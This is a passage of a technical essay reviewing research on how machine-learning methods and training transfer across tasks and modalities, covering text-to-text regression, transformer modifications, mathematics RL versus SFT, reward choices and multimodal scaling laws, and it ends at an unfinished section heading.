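Language models can combine classification and regression more fully, by writing both kinds of answer as text. In 2019, Google researchers introduced T5, a transformer that handles every language task by turning one text into another. To classify a film review, it writes "positive" or "negative". For one regression task, rating the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, the researchers rounded the ratings to the nearest 0.2 and trained T5 to write them out, for example as "2.6". This turned regression into a choice among 21 short strings, with the same output layer and loss as translation.

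Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, examined whether producing a number one digit at a time reduces accuracy. Their output module trains with cross-entropy on each digit. Three digits with ten options each can distinguish 1,000 bands, whereas an ordinary classifier would need 1,000 separate outputs. With proper tuning, the module did about as well as a standard regression output on common tabular tasks, and it also gave a full distribution.

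They also worked out how many digits to use. For k binary digits, which make 2^k bands, and N training examples, the expected error in the estimated distribution is approximately

(2^(−2k) / 12) · ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k / N

where f is the true probability density on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term comes from bands that are too wide to follow the shape of the distribution, and it shrinks fourfold with each extra digit. The second comes from having too few examples in each band, and it doubles. In a simulation with 16,384 examples, the best choice was about five digits, or 32 bands. When examples were scarce and the digits many, the module did better than the formula predicts. Song and Bahri suggest that it may be biased towards smooth distributions, which would keep it from fitting noise.

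Writing numbers as text removes information about the distance between them, so cross-entropy on digits can penalise a close forecast more than a distant one. If the true price is 300 thousand pounds, a forecast of 299 gets all three digits wrong, while a forecast of 900 gets only one wrong. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) restored the information about distance by using reinforcement learning that scores the complete number. Their method beat both digit-by-digit training and standard regression outputs on tables and on measurements of computer code. *RELISH* (2026) describes another way to restore it, in which the model averages possible answers using the probabilities it gives them, and fine-tuning reduces the squared error of that average.

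Sharing a text format doesn't guarantee that knowledge transfers between tasks. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) argues that a text-to-text regression model does not need pre-training on human language and may not benefit from it, and it cites earlier work in which a randomly initialized model learned regression on tables. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) instead uses a frozen pre-trained text network to read code, partly to save computation and partly to reuse what the network learned in pre-training. Both models write their answers as digits, so whether pre-training helps probably depends more on what the model has to read than on whether it outputs a number.

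### Whether better methods carry over

The transformer is the best-known example of a method crossing modalities. Researchers introduced it in 2017 for translating text. In 2020, another team adapted it to images by cutting each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treating the squares like words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 squares, and the rest of the architecture hardly changes. In the first tests, this vision transformer needed pre-training on very large image collections to beat the leading image networks. DINOv3 has the same basic design, and TabPFN adapts the transformer to the cells of a table, though each of these models learned its own weights.

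One famous success is weak evidence of how often new methods carry over, because people remember the methods that spread. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this more systematically, using 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 for finding the answer to a question in a passage of text. They trained and tested each method separately on each of 32 benchmarks, so they never reused weights from one benchmark on another. They then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the methods in the same order.

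Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks rank two methods in the same order in about 85 to 97 per cent of cases. Training on 20,000 examples from SQuAD, a popular benchmark based on Wikipedia, gave nearly the same ranking of methods as training on the full 88,000.

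The trained models transferred much less well than the methods. Liu and colleagues note that a model trained only on SQuAD does poorly on other benchmarks. A better method can therefore be useful on a new dataset even when the model first trained with it is not. The evidence is limited because all 20 methods had originally been tried on SQuAD and every benchmark used the same form of answer. The agreement between benchmarks also broke down on bAbI, a set of small artificial tasks with computer-generated text. Results on other artificial benchmarks agreed with those on the human-written ones when both required similar skills, such as recognising a paraphrase.

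Changes to the transformer have a worse record. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published changes in one software system. They trained the models on the same data, with roughly the same number of parameters or amount of computation where possible. Most of the changes did not help. The table shows the original design, two successful changes and one with mixed results. The translation models were trained from scratch, while the others had T5-style pre-training first.

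| Design | Language understanding | Summarising | Answering from memory | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 71.66 | 17.78 | 23.02 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU (new activation function) | 76.00 | 18.20 | 24.34 | 27.02 |
| RMSNorm (simpler rescaling of values) | 75.45 | 17.94 | 24.07 | 27.14 |
| Transparent attention (extra links between layers) | 54.31 | 10.40 | 21.16 | 26.80 |

Narang and colleagues found that changes to the transformer that helped on one task usually helped on the others. Transparent attention was among the few exceptions, and testing it only on translation would have missed the harm it did on other tasks. Reproducing a published improvement in new software was harder than carrying it from one task to another. The changes that succeeded were mostly small adjustments, designs that needed more parameters or computation, or designs first developed in the same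 software the study used. The study kept the training settings fixed, which may have put some designs at a disadvantage. For one of these, the researchers tried 25 other configurations, but only two improved its result and neither matched the original transformer.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters and compared them on 12 benchmarks. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two changes reliably improved performance, by an average of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points, and five reliably harmed it. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of the two successful changes broke down in all three attempts. They did not tune the settings for each change either, so some of the failures might be fixable.

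Their results also show that training loss can be a poor guide to how well a method performs. A change called sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

Both studies tested only text. Developers have since used some of the same changes in models for tables, but this is weaker evidence because they adopt several at once. TabPFN-3 uses RMSNorm, one of the successful changes in the table above. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabICLv2, a rival model, switched from a standard optimiser to a newer one, Muon, and also changed its architecture and synthetic data.

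Prior Labs built a method inspired by SSMax, which adjusts attention to the length of the input, into TabPFN-3 to help the model handle large tables. This is surprising because SSMax lowered average accuracy by 6 points in Zhao and colleagues' language models, and training broke down at the larger size. The difference in inputs may explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues trained on text sequences of one fixed length, so their tests were unlikely to show SSMax's intended benefit, while a table model has to handle anything from a few dozen rows to a million.

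## Mathematics training and its effect on other language tasks

When researchers test a better method on several tasks, they usually train a separate model for each. Developers of language models often train one model further on a single subject and then use it for many others. Mathematics is a popular choice because a program can easily check the final answers. The model uses the same weights to solve equations, write code, answer medical questions and follow instructions, so training on mathematics could improve or damage its other abilities.

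Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models to see whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks, and then ran their own experiment. They sorted 12 benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning) and non-reasoning (such as following simple instructions).

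### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same problems

The existing models differed in size, data and architecture, but training method was the most consistent predictor of transfer. Huan and colleagues give detailed results for nine models trained by SFT and six trained by RL. All nine SFT models scored lower on average than their base models on the non-reasoning benchmarks, while five of the six RL models scored higher. On the other reasoning benchmarks, all six RL models and eight of the nine SFT models improved.

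This comparison is somewhat biased in favour of RL. All six RL models started from models that had only been pre-trained, whereas seven of the nine SFT models started from models already tuned to follow instructions. Those seven could therefore lose more on the non-reasoning benchmarks.

The experiment removes this difference by starting every model from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and training it on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model wrote worked solutions, and Qwen learned to imitate those that reached the correct answer. For RL, Qwen wrote 16 solutions to each problem and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The SFT scores in the table are for the version that imitated the larger model's long reasoning.

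| Group | Benchmark | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Mathematics | MATH500 (varied problems) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
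| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Other reasoning | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Other reasoning | HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Non-reasoning | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
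| Non-reasoning | HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all 12 benchmarks, although by less than a point on instruction following. The SFT model improved nearly as much at mathematics but got worse at programming and at all four non-reasoning tasks.

### What the Transferability Index measures

Huan and colleagues summarise such results with the Transferability Index (TI). They first average the relative gains within each group of benchmarks:

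ΔR(group) = mean of [(score after training − base score) / base score]

They then divide by the gain on mathematics:

TI(group) = ΔR(group) / ΔR(mathematics) × 100%

An index of 50 per cent means the other tasks improved half as much as mathematics, in relative terms. A negative index means they got worse.

Recalculating the RL model's index from the scores in the table gives about 84 per cent, although the paper reports 79.6. The model's relative gains are 328, 309, 45 and 21 per cent in mathematics, with a mean of 176, and 35, 37, 511 and 7 per cent on other reasoning, with a mean of 148. The index is the second mean divided by the first. The paper also reports an average score of 60.0 for the RL model on other reasoning, but the model's four scores average about 51.

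Most of the 84 per cent comes from ACPBench, where the base score was only 10.7. Recalculating without that benchmark gives about 15 per cent. The index for non-reasoning tasks also depends heavily on one benchmark, CoQA, where the base score was 10.0. It is 29 per cent with all four benchmarks but about 5 per cent without CoQA.

The jump on ACPBench probably has little to do with mathematics. The questions are multiple-choice, and the base model's original score of 10.7 per cent is lower than random guessing would normally produce. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later tested the same base model and measured 54.3. The original score may therefore be low because the model often failed to answer in the format the scoring program required, a problem that almost any further training would fix.

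Including ACPBench changes which method scores higher on other reasoning tasks. With it, the recalculated index for the SFT model is about 86 per cent, slightly higher than for RL. (The paper prints 68.6, which is also that model's score on ACPBench and may be a copying error.) Without it, the SFT model's index is about zero, against 15 per cent for RL. A second SFT model, which was trained on answers written without extended reasoning, has a published index of 741.5 per cent because it hardly improved at mathematics, which makes the index's denominator very small. Without ACPBench, its index is about −25 per cent.

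The 15 per cent figure may itself be too low, because the low starting scores on AIME inflate the relative gain in mathematics. In percentage points, the RL model gained an average of 26 on the mathematics benchmarks and almost 10 on the three remaining non-mathematical reasoning benchmarks, a ratio of about 36 per cent. The experiment therefore provides much better evidence that some positive transfer occurred than it does for any particular amount.

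### Why imitation does more damage

RL mostly adjusts the probabilities of text the model could already write, whereas SFT trains it to imitate text from another model. Huan and colleagues measured how much each method changed the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For the RL model, the divergence was 0.084 on mathematics problems and 0.019 on instruction following. For the SFT model without extended reasoning, it was 0.372 and 0.283.

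One test prompt asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The researchers compared each model's reply with the base model's predictions. The ranking had changed for only 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the RL model's reply, but for 158 in the SFT model's, many of them words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The SFT model had apparently applied habits from mathematical problem-solving to a task that doesn't need them.

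Huan and colleagues also measured how far training shifted the models' internal representations. RL caused the smallest shifts, but on non-reasoning tasks its shift was only slightly smaller than that of SFT with long reasoning (36.9 against 38.2). The two models' scores on those tasks differed greatly, so the size of the shift can't explain much of the damage to performance.

The experiment also does not completely isolate the effect of imitation, because the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. These rates are typical for the two methods, so the result is useful to developers who use standard settings. It is less clear how much damage SFT would do at a lower learning rate.

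Part of the damage may be to how the model writes its answers rather than to what it knows, so a test of written answers could greatly overstate how much it has forgotten. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment, the model scored zero on HaluEval and on a set of science questions. For HeadQA and MC-TACO, they instead used the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so it didn't have to write anything. The same model's score rose slightly on HeadQA, from 36.1 to 36.4, and from 50.0 to 66.7 on MC-TACO.

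### The same mathematics problems, with different models

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already instruction-tuned, on nearly the same mathematics problems. They tested both models on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Qwen, base | Qwen, after RL | Gemma, base | Gemma, after RL |
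|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
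| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

After mathematics training, Qwen's and Gemma's scores changed in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, although on two of those eight at least one model's change was smaller than a point. The training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the reverse effect on Gemma.

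On these scores, the Transferability Index is about 20 per cent for Qwen and about −34 per cent for Gemma. The four other-reasoning benchmarks are the same as before, but one of the mathematics benchmarks is different. Qwen's figure is close to the 15 per cent found earlier without ACPBench, and this time it isn't due to a single benchmark. Gemma's figure exaggerates small losses because Gemma gained little in mathematics. The two models differ in both training stage and design, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the disagreement.

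Even for Qwen, the two studies disagree on some results. Huan and colleagues found small improvements in following instructions and spotting false content after RL, while Cheng and colleagues found losses of about 7 points on both. Cheng and colleagues also found that SFT beat RL on AIME 2024, 63.0 to 33.1, whereas RL came out ahead in the first study. The two experiments used the same base model and almost the same data, so differences this large are a reason not to rely on any single score.

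Both models became somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests after RL on mathematics. SFT had a much larger effect, lowering Qwen's score on WildGuardTest from 74.0 to 24.5. The training data had nothing to do with harmful requests, and a developer who tested only mathematics and coding after training would have missed the change.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added to the mathematics. It scored higher than the version trained on mathematics alone on both CodeContests (30.2 against 23.6) and AIME 2024 (46.2 against 33.1). The AIME improvement may be transfer from programming to mathematics. However, the version with added programming did slightly worse at using tools and following instructions.

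A more direct test for forecasters is whether the early part of a training run predicts the rest. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the scores from the first 200 steps of RL, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning, so a forecaster who had observed transfer for 200 steps would still have had trouble projecting it further.

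### How a preference for one strategy spreads

To explain these mixed results, Cheng and colleagues examined how Qwen solved problems before and after RL on mathematics. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 solutions from each version and used a language model to group the solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, and the trained model used one of them, a form of binary search, all 16 times.

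About 13 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence that RL taught new strategies, because a strategy the base model used only occasionally could easily not appear in 16 attempts.

The researchers then built a simplified mathematical model in which a language model solves a problem x in two stages. It first chooses a strategy z, and then uses that strategy to write an answer y:

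π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the language model assigns. RL makes a strategy more likely if it solves the training problems. How far this preference spreads to a new problem x′ depends on the feature overlap between x′ and each training problem x_i:

c(x′, x_i) = ⟨φ(x′), φ(x_i)⟩ / ‖φ(x_i)‖²

The function φ turns a problem into a list of numbers, its features, and the angle brackets denote the dot product of two such lists. The overlap of a problem with itself is 1, and the overlap of two problems with unrelated features is 0. After t units of training, the probability of choosing strategy z on the new problem is proportional to

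π_0(z | x′) · ∏_i [π_t(z | x_i) / π_0(z | x_i)]^c(x′, x_i)

The first factor is the base model's preference. Each remaining factor is the change training made on one training problem, raised to the power of the overlap.

Suppose a model has one training problem and two strategies, algebra and trying every case. Training raises the probability of algebra on that problem from 50 to 90 per cent. On a new problem, the base model would choose algebra 20 per cent of the time. The formula raises this to 43 per cent if the overlap is 0.5 and to 69 per cent if it is 1. If the overlap is 0, the probability stays at 20 per cent.

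This helps on some new problems and hurts on others. If the language model always carries out its strategy correctly, an overlap of 0.5 raises the success rate from 20 to 43 per cent on a problem that only algebra can solve, but lowers it from 80 to 57 per cent on one that can only be solved by trying every case. A large overlap can therefore produce strong positive or strong negative transfer. In the theoretical limit of long training, the model keeps only the strategies with the most support from overlapping training problems, and fails at any task that needs a different one.

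The mathematical model also suggests why SFT causes more forgetting. RL rewards every strategy that produces correct answers and keeps the base model's relative preferences among them. SFT reinforces only the strategies in the example solutions, so its effects depend on whether those strategies suit the model being trained. The example solutions came from a larger Qwen model, and training on them harmed Gemma much more than it harmed Qwen. After SFT, Gemma did worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

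A narrower choice of strategies can also hide losses within mathematics. With a single attempt per problem, RL raised Qwen's success rate on AIME 2024 from 15.7 to 33.5 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 90.0 to 83.3 per cent, a drop of only two of the exam's 30 problems. Both figures rose on the BoxNet puzzle, which the base model rarely solved. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model's average single-attempt score to judge what it can do with many attempts.

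The formula makes strong assumptions, including that the features stay fixed during training and that the training problems have unrelated features. Cheng and colleagues say their benchmark results are compatible with the formula, which is a weaker test than predicting the results in advance. A forecaster would also need to know which strategies solve the target task.

### Shared methods and shared topics

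If strategies carry over, a model should learn more from problems solved by the same method than from problems on the same topic. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They built four sets of 500 problems, one for each combination of topic (probability or combinatorics) and method (invariant reasoning or double counting). Invariant reasoning means finding a quantity that stays the same as other things change, and double counting means counting one collection in two ways and comparing the results.

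When the target was probability problems that call for invariant reasoning, the researchers trained one copy of a language model on combinatorics problems with invariant reasoning, which share only the method with the target. They trained another copy on probability problems with double counting, which share only the topic. They then tested both copies on the target problems. They repeated this with each of the four problem sets as the target, so each set served once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source. A set with better examples would therefore not favour shared method or shared topic in the average.

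The copies that shared a method with the target did better in all 20 comparisons, which covered five base models and four targets. The average advantage was 10.8 percentage points, and it ranged from 8.2 to 16.2 across models. In a second experiment, which used number theory and geometry with two other methods, the same-method copies again did better in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 14.3 points.

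In the first experiment, training Qwen on problems that shared the target's method raised its average accuracy by 9.9 points compared with the base model, while training on problems that shared the target's topic lowered it by 6.3 points. The same-topic problems helped less even though they were closer to the target on standard measures of text similarity.

These results fit the account of strategy choice, although Goudarzi and colleagues used SFT on worked solutions and did not measure feature overlap. A language model generated the problems, and the researchers kept only those for which three other models agreed on the method. Ordinary problems often allow several methods or combine them, so the advantage may be smaller with ordinary training data.

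Translating a problem into another language changes neither its topic nor its method. Under Cheng and colleagues' formula, training on English problems should help with Spanish versions to the extent that the language model represents the two versions similarly. None of these experiments isolates the effect of language, and Huan and colleagues used only the English problems from the bilingual OlympiadBench. All their benchmarks are also in text, although models can apply reasoning learned from text to images and audio.

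### Between mathematics and open-ended conversation

No program can check a draft speech or a piece of advice the way it can check a mathematics answer, so developers usually train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Comparisons between training with program-checked answers and training with a reward model tend to change both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

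They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base by RL, each on 5,000 prompts of competition mathematics, questions from the web on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat. The table shows results on mathematics (MATH500, and AIME averaged over three years), programming (HumanEval) and conversation (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard). The conversation scores are the share of responses that another language model rated above a reference response.

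| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
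| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Transfer was stronger from chat to mathematics than in the other direction. On MATH500, chat training raised the score by 7.6 points, about 93 per cent of the gain from training on mathematics with an answer checker. That mathematics training produced about 45 per cent of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard. Mathematics training had a clearer advantage over chat training on the harder AIME problems.

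The prompts and the reward both affected conversational ability. Switching from the answer checker to the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 12.7 points when training used web questions, but by only 4.4 when it used mathematics problems, where responses can differ less in quality apart from the final answer. Even with the reward model, the model trained on mathematics prompts scored far below the one trained on chat.

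Surprisingly, chat training, which never used a correct answer, improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4 and the HumanEval score to 83.5. A likely explanation is that the pre-trained model already had much of the skill and that several kinds of RL can bring it out. If so, some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to programming may be an effect that other kinds of RL also produce. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also recognise correct reasoning to some extent.

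The order of training also matters. A model trained on mathematics and then on chat scored 83.2 on MATH500, higher than with either alone. When mathematics came second, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although the Arena-Hard score hardly changed. A developer who used a single stage of training would have seen only the positive transfer from mathematics to conversation.

The main pattern also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen. When a different language model judged the conversations, the scores were much lower, but the chat-trained model still came first. The experiments used relatively small models and answers of limited length, so it is unclear whether chat training can replace mathematics training for models that reason at length.

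Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied how much accuracy a developer can guarantee on problems the model has never seen. They used RL to train versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries). They then transferred what each version had learned into a very small set of adjustments to the original model.

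The guarantee is the accuracy on training problems minus a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustments and shrinks as the number of training problems increases. In each of the four domains, the adjustments took up less than a kilobyte but preserved between 84 and 97 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary RL training. The guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy in all four. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that training gave the model new capabilities. But such small adjustments also fit the view that RL mainly brings out abilities the model already has.

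These guarantees cover only new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues also calculated bounds for every pairing of a training domain with a different test domain, such as mathematics with SQL. Each bound is a lower limit on accuracy and requires labelled problems from the test domain, so a developer who trains a model on mathematics still has to test it on SQL to guarantee anything about its SQL performance. With the 4,096 problems and 64 answers per problem used in the study, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 2.4 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

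## Text, images and audio trained in one model

The benchmarks in the mathematics experiments were all in text. Many developers now train one model on text, images and audio together. Training on text about bicycles might help such a model recognise one in a photograph, but text might also take up parameters that the model needs for images. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, estimated how much each modality helps or harms the others. They ran 268 training experiments, each using up to 150 billion tokens, on models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters.

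### Tokens and experts

Text tokens are words or pieces of words. Separate networks convert images and audio into tokens from fixed lists of about 131,000 image tokens and 4,000 audio tokens. The model learns to predict the next token, whatever its modality.

All the models in the study are mixtures of experts, in which part of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In these models, one expert in each layer processes every token, and a router picks two of the other 16 for each token. The largest model therefore uses 2.6 billion of its 8.3 billion parameters on any one token. Some experts could in principle specialise in text and others in images, which might limit interference between the two.

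The researchers measured loss separately for each modality. Their image data were captioned pictures, half with the picture first and half with the caption first, so the image loss covers caption text as well as pictures.

### Building the formula

The starting point is the ordinary scaling law for a single modality m:

L_m = E_m + A_m / N^α_m + B_m / D_m^β_m

L_m is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D_m is the number of training tokens from that modality. E_m is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. For text, the fit gives 1.91 for E_m and 0.34 for both exponents, so ten times as much text cuts the third term by a little over half.

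When a model also trains on other modalities, some of its parameters go to them. The formula therefore replaces N with the effective number of parameters:

N_eff = N · exp(c_m · (1 − h_m))

Here h_m is modality m's share of the training tokens, so 1 − h_m is the share of the other modalities. If c_m is negative, the other modalities reduce the capacity available to m.

The other modalities can also change how much the model learns from each token of m. The formula replaces D_m with the effective amount of data:

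D_eff = D_m · exp(Σ_k v_k→m · h_k)

The sum runs over the other modalities k. The transfer coefficient v_k→m is positive if modality k helps with m and negative if it interferes. As in Hernandez and colleagues' study of text and Python, the unit of transfer is an equivalent amount of target data. Khandelwal and colleagues used an exponential because simply subtracting tokens could leave a modality with less than zero data. Substituting both quantities gives the law for a mixture:

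L_m = E_m + A_m / N_eff^α_m + B_m / D_eff^β_m

The full version also gives less weight to repeated data. A second pass over the same images counts for about 63 per cent as much as new images, and a third pass for only 23 per cent.

### How much the modalities interfere

The table shows the transfer coefficients. Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the formula five times, each on a random 90 per cent of the runs, to check whether the coefficients were stable. The last column shows the main coefficient applied to an equal mixture of the two modalities.

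| Source and target | Coefficient | Mean of refits (± standard deviation) | Change in effective target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images to text | −0.558 | −0.595 ± 0.104 | −24% |
| Text to images | −0.583 | −0.605 ± 0.088 | −25% |
| Images to audio | −0.795 | −0.825 ± 0.174 | −33% |
| Text to audio | −0.102 | −0.240 ± 0.118 | −5% |
| Audio to text | +0.146 | +0.043 ± 0.292 | Unclear |
| Audio to images | +0.130 | −0.014 ± 0.206 | Unclear |

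Text and images interfere with each other about equally, and images interfere most with audio. Audio has no reliable effect on text or images. The effect of text on audio is also uncertain. When the researchers left out one model size at a time, the coefficient for that effect averaged −0.411, four times the main estimate.

Suppose a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens. Images then make up one-eleventh of the mixture, and −0.558 × 1/11 is about −0.051, so the model learns from its text as if it had about 5 per cent less of it, or roughly 50 billion fewer tokens. The loss rises by a much smaller percentage. With an exponent of 0.34, having 5 per cent less effective data raises the data term by only about 1.7 per cent, and that term is only part of the loss.

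The modalities also compete for parameters. The capacity coefficients are −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. If a modality supplies 10 per cent of the training tokens, its effective number of parameters falls to 66 per cent of the total for text, 47 per cent for images and 19 per cent for audio. A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore have the equivalent of about 1.5 billion for audio.

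The experts did not specialise by modality, possibly because the training procedure encouraged the model to use all its experts equally. In the largest model, text and image tokens went to the same experts in almost the same proportions, which suggests that the modalities compete inside shared experts.

The evidence for competition is stronger than the evidence for any particular transfer coefficient. Removing the capacity terms from the formula raised its average error by 38 per cent, while removing all six transfer coefficients barely changed the average error and raised the largest error from 2.2 to 2.6 per cent. Competition and transfer are also hard to separate because, in a mixture of text and images, both depend on the images' share of the tokens. The fit can distinguish them only by how the loss changes with model size and the amount of data.

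### Understanding images and generating them

The coefficient of −0.583 from text to images combines two tasks: image understanding, in which the model predicts a caption from a picture, and image generation, in which it predicts the picture's tokens from the caption. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two separately, the coefficient from text was +0.400 for understanding and −0.716 for generation. In an equal mixture, these coefficients amount to 22 per cent more effective data for understanding and 30 per cent less for generation.

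Text therefore helps with one image task and interferes with another, but the benefit is not visible in the combined coefficient. A reader who saw only that coefficient would wrongly expect that adding text makes a model learn less about describing images from each captioned picture.

Part of the +0.400 may come from ordinary transfer from text to text, rather than transfer between modalities. A caption is text, and a model that has read a lot of text can often guess the next word of a caption without using the picture. After "a man riding a", for instance, "bicycle" is a reasonable guess. Measuring the gain only on words that the model can't guess without the picture would help separate the two kinds of transfer. The coefficient also applies only to the data term. Extra text still reduces the effective number of parameters for images, so the coefficient alone doesn't show that the total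 loss on captions falls.

### Predicting new training runs

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the formula on three runs they had not used to fit it. One trained a larger model, with 12.6 billion parameters, from scratch. The other two continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter model previously trained only on text. The table shows the error as a percentage of the measured loss. A positive number means the predicted loss was too high.

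| Training run | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model: 185bn text tokens, 7.5bn image, 7.5bn audio | +2.5 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Text model, then 10bn text, 20bn image, 20bn audio | −6.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Text model, then 40bn text, 5bn image, 5bn audio | −1.0 | +1.7 | −0.1 |

Eight of the nine predictions were within 2.6 per cent. These errors look small partly because much of the loss is the fixed amount E, which adding data or parameters cannot reduce. In the first run, the text loss was 2.43, and E accounts for 1.91 of that in the formula. The prediction was off by 0.06, or about 12 per cent of the remaining 0.52.

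The formula's one large error came when the text model switched to a mixture that was 80 per cent images and audio. The model's text loss rose sharply and had not settled by the end of the run. The formula includes the number of tokens of each kind the model has seen but not their order, so it can't represent this kind of forgetting.

Predictions also depend on the range of model sizes used to fit the formula. The largest error on the 8.3-billion-parameter models fell from 8.3 per cent with only the two smallest sizes to 2.5 per cent with five. The researchers also used the formula to plan a model with 120 billion parameters, and calculated that it should use only 9.7 trillion of 15 trillion available text tokens. That is a long extrapolation, to almost ten times the parameters and about 75 times the data of the largest run they tested.

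The coefficients are specific to one set of tokenisers (the programs that turn data into tokens), one architecture and one choice of datasets. Khandelwal and colleagues present the formula as a method for fitting such laws and do not regard the numbers as universal. The coefficients also predict losses, not task scores, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment with sigmoid attention showed that the two can diverge widely.

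The formula's main limitation for comparing transfer within and between modalities is that it has no coefficient for transfer within a modality. It counts all text tokens fully towards text, whether they contain prose, mathematics or code, so it can estimate how much images interfere with text but not how much code helps with prose.

### Whether larger models compete less

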